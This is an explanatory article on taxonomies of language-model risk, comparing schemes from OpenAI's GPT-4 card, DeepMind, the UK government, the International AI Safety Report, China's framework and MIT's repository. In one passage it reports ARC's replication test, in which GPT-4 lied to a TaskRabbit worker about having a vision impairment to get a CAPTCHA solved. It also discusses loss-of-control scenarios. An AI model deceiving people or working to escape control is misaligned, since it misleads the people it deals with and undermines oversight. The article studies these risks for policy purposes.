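# Systemic, malicious and theoretical risks of advanced language models: how the categories are built, what they cover and where they fail

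## What does it mean to sort language model risks as systemic, malicious or theoretical?

Large language models are AI models trained on large amounts of text to write, translate, summarise and answer questions. Hundreds of millions of people have started using them since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers, companies and governments have tried to classify the risks, and one common scheme divides them into systemic, malicious and theoretical. Systemic risks come from the models themselves or from their wide use. Malicious risks come from people who use a model to do harm. Theoretical risks are supported by argument or laboratory tests, but nobody has yet observed the harm in the world. The labels vary between writers, and "systemic" alone has three meanings in current use.

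### The basic terms

A harm is damage to something people value, such as when a fraudster takes a pensioner's savings. The AI incident records of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, include harms to rights, physical safety and economic assets, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). A hazard is an event, activity or situation that could lead to harm, such as hospital nurses looking up drug doses with a chatbot that sometimes invents them.

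*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. For a hospital patient, the risk from a wrong dose depends on how likely the mistake is and how badly it would hurt them. The simplest way to combine the two is multiplication. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing £100 and a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing £10,000 both give an expected loss of 10 pence. The definition does not require multiplication, and many people would give the larger loss extra weight. Either way, the calculation needs a probability, and for some AI risks there are no past cases from which to estimate one.

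General-purpose AI means models and systems that can do many kinds of task. A chatbot that drafts letters, writes code and explains a tax form is general-purpose, unlike a chess program. Advanced language models are the main example. Their risks are hard to list because nobody can predict all their uses.

A risk taxonomy is a set of categories for sorting risks by stated criteria. Each criterion is a question whose answer decides which category a risk belongs in. For example, a bank that divides its risks into those that fall on customers and those that fall on shareholders has a small taxonomy, and its criterion is who bears the loss.

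### What a taxonomy is for

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, is a good example of a list of risks in use. A system card describes a model's risks, the tests its developer ran and the safeguards the developer added. OpenAI attached this one to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and newer models have made several of the card's findings out of date.

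The list helped OpenAI find risks. The company asked more than 50 experts in fields such as fairness, disinformation, chemistry, nuclear risk, economics and healthcare to try to make early versions of the model misbehave, a practice known as red teaming. It chose the fields partly from risks that earlier models had already shown. A search of this kind mostly finds risks that fit the searchers' existing categories. OpenAI conceded that its testers tended to have university or industry backgrounds and ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that the selection probably favoured risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind.

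Different people also study and address the risks under different headings. Outside security specialists examined whether GPT-4 could find and exploit flaws in software, while forecasters with good track records estimated how its release would affect competition between AI developers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with crime. For overreliance, where users trust the model too much and miss its mistakes, OpenAI wrote that the remedy depends especially on the companies that build products on the model, and it urged them to explain the model's limits to their customers.

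The most practical use of these categories may be in choosing safeguards. Training a model to refuse requests helps against a would-be money launderer but does little for a student who asks an innocent history question and gets an invented answer, since there is nothing in the request to refuse. To reduce invented answers, OpenAI trained GPT-4 further on data from earlier models. On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false claims about the world, and 29 points higher at sticking to a supplied text.

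OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) later gave categories a more formal role. It included a scorecard with ratings from low to critical, and OpenAI's rules allowed it to deploy only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place. A risk missing from the scorecard has no score, so this rule cannot block a release because of it.

### The three questions

A risk is "systemic", in the broad sense used here, if the harm comes from the system itself or from its wide use. A model that invents facts in ordinary use is an example of the first. The second kind of harm appears only when many people rely on the same model. OpenAI gave the example of several banks that consult GPT-4 about dangers in the economy. Their decisions might become more alike and create a financial risk that did not exist before, even if no single bank did anything foolish.

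The malicious group covers harms that someone intends to cause. Bengio and colleagues describe scammers who clone the voice of an executive or a family member and trick the victim into transferring money. The software works as its makers designed it, and the harm comes from the scammer's intent.

A risk is classed as theoretical when no one has shown the harm to happen. The usual example is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Evidence about these risks comes from modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. The label describes the evidence available on a given date, and that evidence can change while the mechanism stays the same. It does not mean that the risk is unlikely or unimportant.

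Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They have no theoretical category and instead discuss the strength of the evidence separately for each. This separation makes sense because "systemic" concerns where a harm starts and "malicious" concerns what someone intended, while "theoretical" concerns whether anyone has observed the harm. The same risk can therefore fit more than one label.

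### Sorting the headings of the GPT-4 card

OpenAI listed twelve risks in the card without grouping them. It warned in a footnote that the list was not meant as an optimal taxonomy and that its categories could overlap. It added that bias, misinformation and harmful content are often so intertwined that separating them can narrow the problem.

Sorting the twelve headings therefore requires deciding which question comes first. The table starts with intent, so headings that mainly concern people who want to do harm go under "malicious". Of the rest, those for which OpenAI described no harm that had already happened go under "theoretical", and the others go under "systemic". A dagger marks a heading that is hard to sort.

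| Group | Headings in the card |
|---|---|
| Malicious | Harmful content†; disinformation and influence operations; proliferation of conventional and unconventional weapons; cybersecurity† |
| Theoretical | Potential for risky emergent behaviors; interactions with other systems†; economic impacts†; acceleration† |
| Systemic | Hallucinations; harms of representation, allocation, and quality of service; privacy†; overreliance |

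Some risks are easy to sort. "Hallucinations", the field's word for invented or unfounded statements, occur without any ill will. So do harms of representation, allocation and quality of service, which include stereotyped answers and weaker performance in some languages. Disinformation is clearly malicious, because OpenAI limited that heading to content intended to mislead.

Weapons proliferation can also be classed as malicious, because it starts with a person's purpose. OpenAI's testers compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on a set of questions and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without loss of accuracy. OpenAI noted that a weapon maker also needs materials and laboratory equipment, which are often hard to get. Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, interviewed one of the testers, Lauren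 Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations. She thought that much of the risk came from malicious actors who exist anyway, and that the model was "just another tool for them to use". But OpenAI reported no weapon that anyone had made with GPT-4's help, so a reader who asks about evidence before intent would call this risk theoretical.

The clearest theoretical entry is "potential for risky emergent behaviors". OpenAI was concerned about power-seeking, because a system with almost any goal might do better if it gathered money and computing resources and avoided shutdown. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested one part of this idea. It connected early versions of GPT-4 to a program that let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether the resulting system, given a cloud server and a small amount of money, could earn more money, set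 up more copies and make itself harder to stop.

The model was ineffective at all of this, though it completed some of the steps. In one task, it had to get a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker sent the solution. OpenAI called autonomous replication speculative. It also called the results preliminary, because ARC could not give the model extra training for the task and never had the final version. An argument, plus a test in which the model completes a few steps but not the whole task, is fairly typical evidence for a theoretical risk.

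Privacy is harder to place. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) covers leaking, generating and correctly inferring private information, which can happen by accident or because someone asked. GPT-4's training data may have included personal information from public sources, and that risk comes from the system itself. But OpenAI also warned that someone could combine the model with outside data to try to identify a private individual, and this use may be malicious, as it would be for a stalker. Published taxonomies also disagree about privacy. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) placed it among the systemic risks, beside labour markets and copyright. In a policy brief, Maham and Küspert (2023) placed privacy violations under unreliability and kept "systemic" for matters such as economic inequality. Bengio and colleagues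 left privacy out in 2026, when they narrowed their scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

The date of the evidence matters most when classifying cybersecurity risks. In 2023, the outside specialists found that GPT-4 could explain some software flaws if the code was short enough, and that it could draft realistic phishing emails, which trick people into giving away information such as passwords, if it had background on the target. It did poorly at building working attacks on the flaws, and OpenAI concluded that it was no improvement on existing tools for exploiting vulnerabilities or moving through a network. On that evidence, much of the cybersecurity risk was close to theoretical. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were actively using general-purpose AI in their operations, and that an AI agent in one competition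 had identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Cybersecurity risks can also be unintended, as when a model gives a programmer insecure code.

Economic impacts have moved in a similar way. In the card, OpenAI wrote about possible job losses. Three years later, Bengio and colleagues, who count labour market effects as systemic, found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing. A table drawn up today would probably list economic impacts under "systemic", though still with a dagger.

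Two other headings are also hard to sort because each covers different kinds of risk. "Interactions with other systems" includes both the bank example and an experiment in which a tester linked GPT-4 to chemistry and shopping tools and had it find purchasable alternatives to a leukemia drug. The drug was a harmless choice for the test, but OpenAI noted that someone could repeat the procedure with a dangerous compound. "Harmful content" ranges from material for planning attacks to advice on self-harm, and "malicious" poorly describes a person in distress who asks for such advice.

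Acceleration fits these categories worst. OpenAI used the term for the risk that releasing GPT-4 might push rival developers into a race, lowering safety standards, spreading bad norms and speeding up AI development. It gave this risk as one reason for spending six months on safety research before the launch. Its forecasters predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the model more quietly would each reduce acceleration. The risk is listed as "theoretical" because the evidence was largely forecasts, but that label doesn't show its cause. Even if the model works properly and no user means harm, the danger can come from how competing companies and countries respond to one another, which none of the three questions covers.

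## Where does this way of dividing the risks come from?

The three-way division grew out of an older division into accident and misuse. Between 2019 and 2026, several groups of writers added to those two categories or rearranged them, and they disagreed about what the extra category should cover. None of the main documents uses "systemic", "malicious" and "theoretical" as its three headings. The labels loosely summarise several schemes that sort risks by different criteria.

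### Accident, misuse and structure

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe described the division into misuse and accidents as a prevailing approach in the field. Misuse is the unethical use of AI. The clearest cases are malicious, such as releasing a faked video to cause political disruption. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. The division depends on whether a person's conduct or a machine's behaviour went wrong just before the harm.

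The distinction between misuse and accidents also divided the work. People who studied misuse looked to fields such as biotechnology, where the same discovery can help or harm, and discussed whether someone should review AI research before publication. People who studied accidents turned to machine learning engineers for algorithms that humans could interpret and that would not fail catastrophically in unfamiliar conditions.

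Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this approach missed a great deal because both halves of it focus on the last step in a causal chain. One of their examples was the First World War. According to one prominent account, European railways contributed to the war because their interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Nobody misused the railways, and the trains ran as intended. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, so the example is more useful as an illustration than as evidence that such causes are common.

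Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective, which considers how a technology changes the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions, and how those incentives affect the technology in turn. One way to recognise a structural risk is to imagine changing a single person. A less malicious user would prevent a misuse, and a more careful engineer would prevent an accident. A structural risk would stay about the same, because the next person in that position would face the same pressures. They compared this to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may matter more than the event that set it off.

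Their example of AI changing incentives was nuclear war. AI might help one country track another's missiles and submarines so well that the other could no longer be sure of striking back after an attack. Even a government with purely defensive aims would then feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, and the war that followed might not involve any AI systems. They conceded that it was unclear how plausible this scenario was.

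They illustrated the opposite direction with a real case, in which a self-driving Uber car killed someone in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

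The crash was an accident, but it also had a structural cause, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to apply the structural perspective to the same events as the other two. Most later schemes instead have a third category and put each risk in only one category, though some of the topics stayed the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples of structural effects included monopolies, job losses and the erosion of privacy. Six years later, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) listed market concentration, labour market risks and privacy risks as "systemic".

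### Six areas of harm from language models

The pair of accident and misuse covered all of AI, from drones to recommendation engines. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, made a scheme for language models in particular. They worked at the AI company DeepMind and finished in summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. They found 21 risks and put them in six areas:

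- discrimination, exclusion and toxicity (four risks)
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data (three)
- misinformation harms (three)
- malicious uses (four)
- human-computer interaction harms (three)
- automation, access and environmental harms (four)

The risks are grouped mainly by the kind of harm. A model that reinforces stereotypes belongs in the first area, and one that gives bad medical advice belongs under misinformation. Two areas don't follow this rule. Malicious use depends on what a user or product developer is trying to do, and human-computer interaction covers one type of product, the conversational agent.

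Misuse still had its own category, but it now held only 4 of the 21 risks. Much of what the older scheme would have called accidents was spread over several categories. This was useful because Weidinger and colleagues wanted to trace each risk to its origin and then to possible remedies. A model can leak private data, for example, because the data was in its training set. A developer can remove the data, use training methods that protect privacy, or restrict access to the model. A single category for accidents would not identify any of these remedies. Weidinger and colleagues warned, however, that the origin of a risk is an imperfect guide to its remedy, and that reducing one risk can make another worse. For example, efforts to suppress toxic language can lower a model's performance for some social groups.

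The sixth area is closest to what later writers called systemic risk. It includes environmental harm from running models, worse jobs, damage to creative work and unequal access to the benefits. Weidinger and colleagues write that these risks arise particularly when models are widely used across the economy.

Their way of handling evidence is even more relevant to the "theoretical" label. They marked each risk as "observed" if it had already appeared, or "anticipated" if further work was needed to show it in the real world. This mark was separate from the six areas, so a malicious use could have either mark, and a risk could change from anticipated to observed without moving to another area.

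Weidinger and colleagues left out any risk they expected to depend on capabilities several years away, as well as risks from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. So their label "anticipated" covers less than "theoretical" usually does today. They called the taxonomy a starting point and expected it to need updating.

### Three categories for policymakers

In July 2023, the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, one of the first general laws on AI. OpenAI had published its ungrouped list of GPT-4's risks four months earlier. Maham and Küspert, of a Berlin think tank, wanted to give policymakers a map of the full range of risks from general-purpose models. They cited a 2022 conference version of the DeepMind taxonomy when discussing discrimination, privacy leaks and false medical or legal information. But they put these into one category, unreliability, and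 added two others, misuse and systemic risks.

Each category contains three risks. Unreliability covers discrimination, misinformation together with privacy violations, and accidents. Misuse covers cybercrime, biological threats and politically motivated misuse. Systemic risks cover the concentration of economic power, the spread of a few developers' values through their models, and disruption when society cannot adapt fast enough.

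The categories divide risks by their source. Unreliability comes from models that nobody can fully predict or control, while misuse comes from malicious actors. Systemic risks come from the concentration of development in a few companies and from how quickly people build the models into their lives. Maham and Küspert noted that misuse and systemic risks would remain even if a model were entirely reliable. This is probably the best argument for three categories, since it means that better engineering alone can deal with only one of them. They added that the categories were "not fully separable". For instance, an unreliable model may make it easier to spread disinformation.

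Accidents had once been half of the scheme, and now they were one of three headings under unreliability. The risks under that heading still ranged from an industrial robot that hurts a worker it fails to recognise to existential risks from future models. The evidence for the risks under unreliability also varied, so a reader can't tell from the label alone what kind of evidence supports a risk. On stereotypes, Maham and Küspert cited an experiment with the image generator Stable Diffusion, in which only 7% of the pictures of doctors appeared to show women, although women make up 39% of doctors in the United States. On severe accidents, they had to extrapolate from smaller incidents, such as threatening replies from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, because nobody had yet used general-purpose models in critical large-scale settings.

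The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper from October 2023, divided the risks differently, into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. It was written for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and was not official policy. The biggest change was that loss of control got its own heading. The misuse category changed little. Bias, which Maham and Küspert had counted as unreliability, became a societal harm, alongside job losses and a worse information environment.

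These headings use different criteria. "Societal" describes who suffers, "misuse" describes what someone does, and "loss of control" describes an outcome. A terrorist might give an AI system a goal that leads it to resist human control, which would be both a misuse and a loss of control. The UK government discussed such cases under loss of control.

The UK government's paper described two ways in which control could be lost. People might hand over more and more decisions because AI is cheaper or more effective, and then find it hard to take them back. Or an AI system might act to reduce human control, which would require both a disposition to do so and the ability to succeed. Evidence for the first route came from systems already in use, such as medical algorithms that had misdiagnosed patients. Evidence for the second came from laboratory examples of unintended goals and early signs of relevant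 abilities. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from an opinionated language model, and afterwards they agreed with the model's opinion considerably more often. This is evidence that a model can influence people, which is only one part of the scenario. The paper called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

The UK government also separated risks from "cross-cutting risk factors", conditions that could make several risks worse. These factors included weak safety testing methods, competition that leads developers to underinvest in safety, and concentrated market power. Maham and Küspert had treated concentrated economic power as a risk in its own right. Competition between developers, a clear example of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by structure, was also now classed as a risk factor rather than a risk.

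Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside had given competition a full category a few months earlier. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (June 2023), they divided the sources of catastrophe by type of cause: malicious use (someone's intentions), an AI race (competitive pressure), organisational risks (accidents in complex organisations) and rogue AIs (the difficulty of controlling the AI itself). Because they were interested only in catastrophes, they had no category for everyday bias or invented facts.

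### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at the Bletchley summit agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. Some of the people who worked on it had also worked on the earlier schemes. The report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had been on the panel that commented on the UK discussion paper, as had William Isaac, a co-author of the DeepMind taxonomy. Mazeika joined the writing group for the 2025 edition. These connections may explain some of the resemblance between the schemes, but they don't prove that anyone copied a heading.

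The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, published in May 2024, separated risks from cross-cutting risk factors, as the UK paper did. To give a comprehensive overview, it included some malicious uses that it said might not be serious risks at present, so the inclusion of a use does not mean there was strong evidence for it.

The first full edition followed in January 2025, with contributions from 96 experts. Bengio divided the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions cause harm that the user did not intend. Systemic risks come from widespread deployment rather than directly from the capabilities of individual models. The category therefore depends first on whether someone used the system to cause harm and, if not, on whether the harm comes from the behaviour of a particular system or from wide deployment.

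On these criteria, loss of control is a malfunction, so it returned to the category that includes bias and unreliable answers. This is more consistent than the UK arrangement, but it groups some of the best-documented problems with a scenario that Bengio called hypothetical. In the 2025 edition, all three categories contained some risks that had already occurred and others that might occur within a few years.

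The second edition, from February 2026, has the same three categories but fewer headings:

| Category | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
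| Malfunctions | Reliability issues; bias; loss of control | Reliability challenges; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market risks; global AI research and development divide; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market impacts; risks to human autonomy |

Bengio and colleagues cut the number of headings from 13 to 8 by narrowing the scope to frontier risks, which they called "emerging risks". They dropped the headings for privacy, bias, the environment, copyright, the research divide and market concentration. They thought careful analysis was especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and they wanted to complement other work on the broader effects of AI, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel.

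Weak evidence does not explain why the new scope leaves out biased outputs and privacy violations. In 2025, Bengio listed both among the well-established harms, although researchers had not found evidence that privacy violations were widespread. Loss of control stayed in, even though Bengio and colleagues still wrote, based on evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. If anything, the new scope favours risks that are harder to document.

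The change also raised the share of headings given to malicious uses, from 4 of 13 in 2025 to 4 of 8 in 2026, while systemic risks fell from 6 headings to 2. This happened because the writers decided to cover less, but someone who compared only the tables of contents might think that deliberate harm had become a larger part of the problem.

The only new heading is human autonomy, which means people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. Bengio and colleagues cited early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's outputs without enough scrutiny. Earlier writers had discussed similar problems under other headings. Weidinger and colleagues classed excessive trust in human-like chatbots as a human-computer interaction harm, and the UK government gave automation bias as one reason people might hand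 over control to AI.

### China's framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework also began with two categories. The first version came from TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, called TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. The English text from SESEC, a European project that follows standards work in China, gives the release date as 9 September 2024 (*AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, 2024).

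Version 1.0 separated inherent risks, which come from the technology (such as flawed algorithms or insecure data), from application risks, which come from its use. A year later, the committee added a third category, "derivative risks from AI applications". SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes this category as covering broader effects, including those on society, and counts the new classification and the principles for grading risks as the two most significant changes in version 2.0. The new version came out on 15 September 2025. Lin (2025) reported in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* that the Chinese government had drafted it with research organisations and leading companies, among others.

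The Chinese scheme sorts risks by how far the harm is from the technology itself, starting with the system, then its use, then the effects on society. China Daily linked the scheme's derivative category to potential systemic risks, and it looks similar to the "systemic" category in the International AI Safety Report. Both the Chinese scheme and the older division into accident and misuse started with the system and its use, and people later added a category for wider effects.

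The Chinese framework has no main category for intent, but it still addresses malicious use. China Daily quoted a warning that extremists or terrorists could use AI to learn how to make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A European reader who looked only at the three category names could easily miss this concern.

### The schemes side by side

Malicious use, or misuse, is a main category in all the schemes below except the Chinese one. A category for wide social effects is also common, under the name "systemic", "societal" or "derivative". The remaining category varies much more. Maham and Küspert used unreliability, the UK government used loss of control, and the International AI Safety Report uses malfunctions. Weidinger and colleagues excluded distant, speculative capabilities.

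This division combines two recurring categories, systemic and malicious risks, with a third, theoretical risks, that is based on the state of the evidence. The UK scheme is the nearest match, since loss of control was also its most speculative heading. But the two schemes are not equivalent, because "theoretical" can also include misuse that has not been demonstrated. Ordinary malfunctions have no category of their own, so they have to go under "systemic".

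| Scheme | Date | Categories | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | Before 2019 | Accident; misuse | What went wrong at the last step |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | February 2019 | Accident; misuse; structure as an added perspective | The last step, plus the incentives behind it |
| Weidinger and colleagues | 2021 | Six areas, one of them malicious uses | Mainly the kind of harm, with a separate mark for evidence |
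| Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside | June 2023 | Malicious use; AI race; organisational risks; rogue AIs | Type of cause, for catastrophes only |
| Maham and Küspert | July 2023 | Unreliability; misuse; systemic risks | Source of the risk |
| UK government | October 2023 | Societal harms; misuse; loss of control | Mixed: who suffers, what someone does, the outcome |
| China's framework, version 1.0 | September 2024 | Inherent; application | Technology or its use |
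| Bengio | January 2025 | Malicious use; malfunctions; systemic risks | Intent, then one system or wide deployment |
| China's framework, version 2.0 | September 2025 | Inherent; application; derivative | Distance from the technology |
| Bengio and colleagues | February 2026 | Malicious use; malfunctions; systemic risks | As in 2025, for emerging risks only |

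## How is a risk taxonomy built and tested?

Most of the schemes in the previous section came from experts who read widely, discussed the risks and settled on a set of headings. Whatever method people use, the work has roughly six steps, and builders often return to an earlier one:

1. Set the purpose and scope. A hospital that buys a chatbot needs a different list from a government that worries about pandemics.
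2. Choose the criteria, such as who causes a harm or whether they meant to.
3. Collect candidate risks from research, incident records or interviews.
4. Code the risks, which means giving each one the label that best fits its description.
5. Revise the categories when a risk fits nowhere or fits in several places.
6. Test the result, ideally on new risks and with people who did not build the scheme.

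Expert judgement is quick, and experts can include dangers that nobody has studied yet. But another group of experts might choose different categories, and outsiders can't easily check the reasons for a choice. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) says the way writers select and group catastrophic risks seems "fairly subjective".

A systematic review replaces some of this judgement with written rules for finding and reading documents. Other researchers can follow the same rules, but the review will miss any risk that nobody has written about. Builders can also derive a taxonomy from dimensions by picking a few basic questions and considering the possible combinations of answers. This can point to a combination that nobody has discussed, though some combinations won't match any real risk. In practice the methods mix, because someone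 still has to use judgement to choose the rules or the questions.

### How the MIT team found its documents

The AI Risk Repository is a public database that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland built by systematic review. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The researchers wanted to reduce confusion over names such as "privacy", which can refer to a model that leaks its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

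The team looked for documents that proposed their own classification of AI risks across several industries and places. They excluded work on a single industry, work on a single kind of risk, and anything not in English. After registering their plan, they added the rule about single risks and another about documents on general sources of risk or methods of risk assessment. They disclosed these changes, but such changes leave some room for judgement.

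In April 2024, they searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and seven servers for preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed). References and expert suggestions brought the total to 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts with ASReview, a program that learns from the reviewers' decisions and next shows them the records most likely to be relevant. They planned to stop once 50 records in a row were irrelevant and three other conditions were met, including that four papers they already considered essential had appeared.

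One of the four papers had not appeared because the program had ranked it several thousand places further down. When the reviewers switched to a different machine learning model, it came up within the first two records. This check showed how easily a ranking can place a relevant paper too low to be found. The team screened 7,945 records and left the other 9,343 unread.

They then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Of these, 21 came from the database search, 13 from following citations and 9 from experts. Between May 2024 and December 2025, people recommended another 122 documents, and 31 qualified. Recommendations supplied 40 of the 74 documents, almost twice as many as the database search. The recommendations probably made the collection more complete, but another team following the same search rules would not get the same list.

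The researchers copied each risk in its original wording, so the 1,725 entries include many near-duplicates, and a widely discussed risk can appear dozens of times. For example, the database includes three related taxonomies from Weidinger and co-workers and two editions of the report that Bengio chairs.

The database has grown quickly. The first version, from 2024, had more than 700 risks, according to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (December 2025) reported that version 4 added nine documents and about 200 risk categories. The journal *Patterns* published the paper in March 2026.

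### From six areas to seven domains

Slattery and colleagues built their categories by adapting an existing scheme, a method known as best-fit framework synthesis. Researchers code their material with the scheme, look for themes in whatever doesn't fit, revise the scheme and repeat these steps until every relevant item has a place.

They started from the 2022 conference version of the DeepMind taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues. It covered only language models, but its categories were among the most comprehensive and appeared in many other taxonomies. Its creators had revised it over several publications, and other researchers cited it often. By November 2025, Google Scholar listed 668 citations for this version and 1,106 for the 2021 version.

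The supplement to Slattery and colleagues records how the scheme changed. One researcher coded 100 risks and found three common kinds of misfit:

- failures and limits of AI systems, including systems that pursue their own goals
- security weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them
- competition between developers, and failures to govern them

Some of these gaps were predictable because Weidinger and colleagues had left out risks that depended on distant capabilities. The team added a seventh domain for safety and failures, and put the other risks that did not fit into new subdomains of existing domains. After reviewing another 100 risks, they widened labels that applied only to text. They also dropped a separate heading for lethal autonomous weapons. The final scheme mostly counts these weapons as misuse, because people usually decide to deploy them.

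The researcher then coded the remaining 577 risks. In response to comments on the result, the team split the heading for AI systems that pursue their own goals. One part kept the behaviour, and the other took dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or hacking, which a human criminal could also exploit. The published taxonomy has 24 subdomains in these seven domains:

| Domain | Examples of what it includes | Share of risks |
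|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair treatment of groups; hateful or violent content | 14% |
| Privacy and security | Leaked personal data; attacks on AI systems | 13% |
| Misinformation | False answers; loss of a shared view of reality | 5% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Propaganda; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud | 16% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of autonomy | 7% |
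| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Worse jobs; concentrated power; races between developers; energy use | 19% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Conflict with human goals; unreliable performance; opaque decisions | 26% |

The seventh domain holds about a quarter of the risks. That domain and the new subdomains for attacks on AI systems, competition and governance failure together hold well over a third, so the starting scheme left out a large part of what other writers discuss.

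Its influence is still visible in the other six domains, which closely follow the DeepMind areas. Slattery and colleagues acknowledged that an initial framework shapes how researchers see the risks. They did not repeat the exercise from a different starting point, so it is hard to know how much of the final taxonomy comes from the risks themselves.

### Entity, intent and timing

The domains describe kinds of harm and hazard, but a regulator or engineer also needs to know how a harm comes about. Slattery and colleagues found that existing taxonomies tended to cover either the kinds of harm and hazard or their causes, and that the two did not fit into a single list, so they built a second taxonomy for causes.

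One risk taxonomy started from a 2016 grid of eight pathways to dangerous AI by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The grid separated dangers that arise before an AI system is in use from those that arise afterwards, and divided each group by cause: on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently through the system itself.

Coders had trouble with the term "cause" because it seemed to include intent and timing. The team replaced it with "actor", then with "entity" after an expert objected that a tool is not an actor, since a gun used to kill someone does not itself act. The team also gave every question an "other" option to cover answers outside the listed categories, such as the aliens mentioned in one document.

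The final version has three questions. The team could answer them for 1,480 of the 1,725 risks:

| Question | Answers and shares |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk? | Human 38%; AI 42%; other 20% |
| Intent: is the outcome an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Intentional 35%; unintentional 35%; other 30% |
| Timing: does it occur before or after deployment? | Before 13%; after 62%; other 25% |

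This is a faceted classification, which describes each item by several independent criteria. Online shoe shops use one when they let customers filter by size, colour and price in any order. Here, three questions with three answers each give 27 combinations. The earlier sorting of the GPT-4 headings depended on asking about intent before evidence, but with facets the order of the questions doesn't matter. The disadvantage is that each risk needs three decisions instead of one, and 27 combinations are harder to remember than three headings.

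Risks that humans cause intentionally after deployment make up 18% of the total, and risks that AI systems cause unintentionally after deployment make up 14%. These two combinations roughly match the older division into misuse and accident. Together they cover only about a third of the risks, which suggests that the older division was too narrow, although many of the other descriptions were too vague to code fully.

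The "intentional" category is broader than malice and includes AI systems that pursue harmful goals and employers who deliberately replace workers. Of all the coded risks, 35% were intentional, about 23% were both intentional and attributed to humans, and 16% fell in the domain for malicious actors. Any of these figures could serve as an estimate of how much of the literature concerns malicious risks, depending on how "malicious" is defined.

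The shares also don't measure danger. Coders recorded how writers presented each risk, without estimating its probability or severity, and counted a risk again whenever another document included it. The shares therefore depend on which documents the team included. In the first version, AI systems accounted for 51% of the risks and humans for 34%, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. By 2026 the shares were 42% and 38%, because the team had added documents.

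Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address risks attributed to humans with training requirements and those attributed to AI with technical standards. Matching safeguards to causes is reasonable, but the percentage of risks attributed to each cause does not show how much regulatory effort it deserves.

### Coding one piece of bad medical advice

Suppose a database entry reads, "A chatbot tells a patient that two medicines are safe to take together, and the combination makes her ill." A coder would answer the questions one at a time.

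For entity, the coder asks whose action the description presents as the cause. The patient took the pills, but the trouble started with the chatbot's answer, so the code is "AI". For intent, the coder asks whether the illness was an expected result of pursuing a goal. The chatbot was meant to give useful information, so the harm is "unintentional". The timing is "post-deployment" because the patient is an end user, and deployment means that end users have the product. The domain is misinformation, and the subdomain is false or misleading information.

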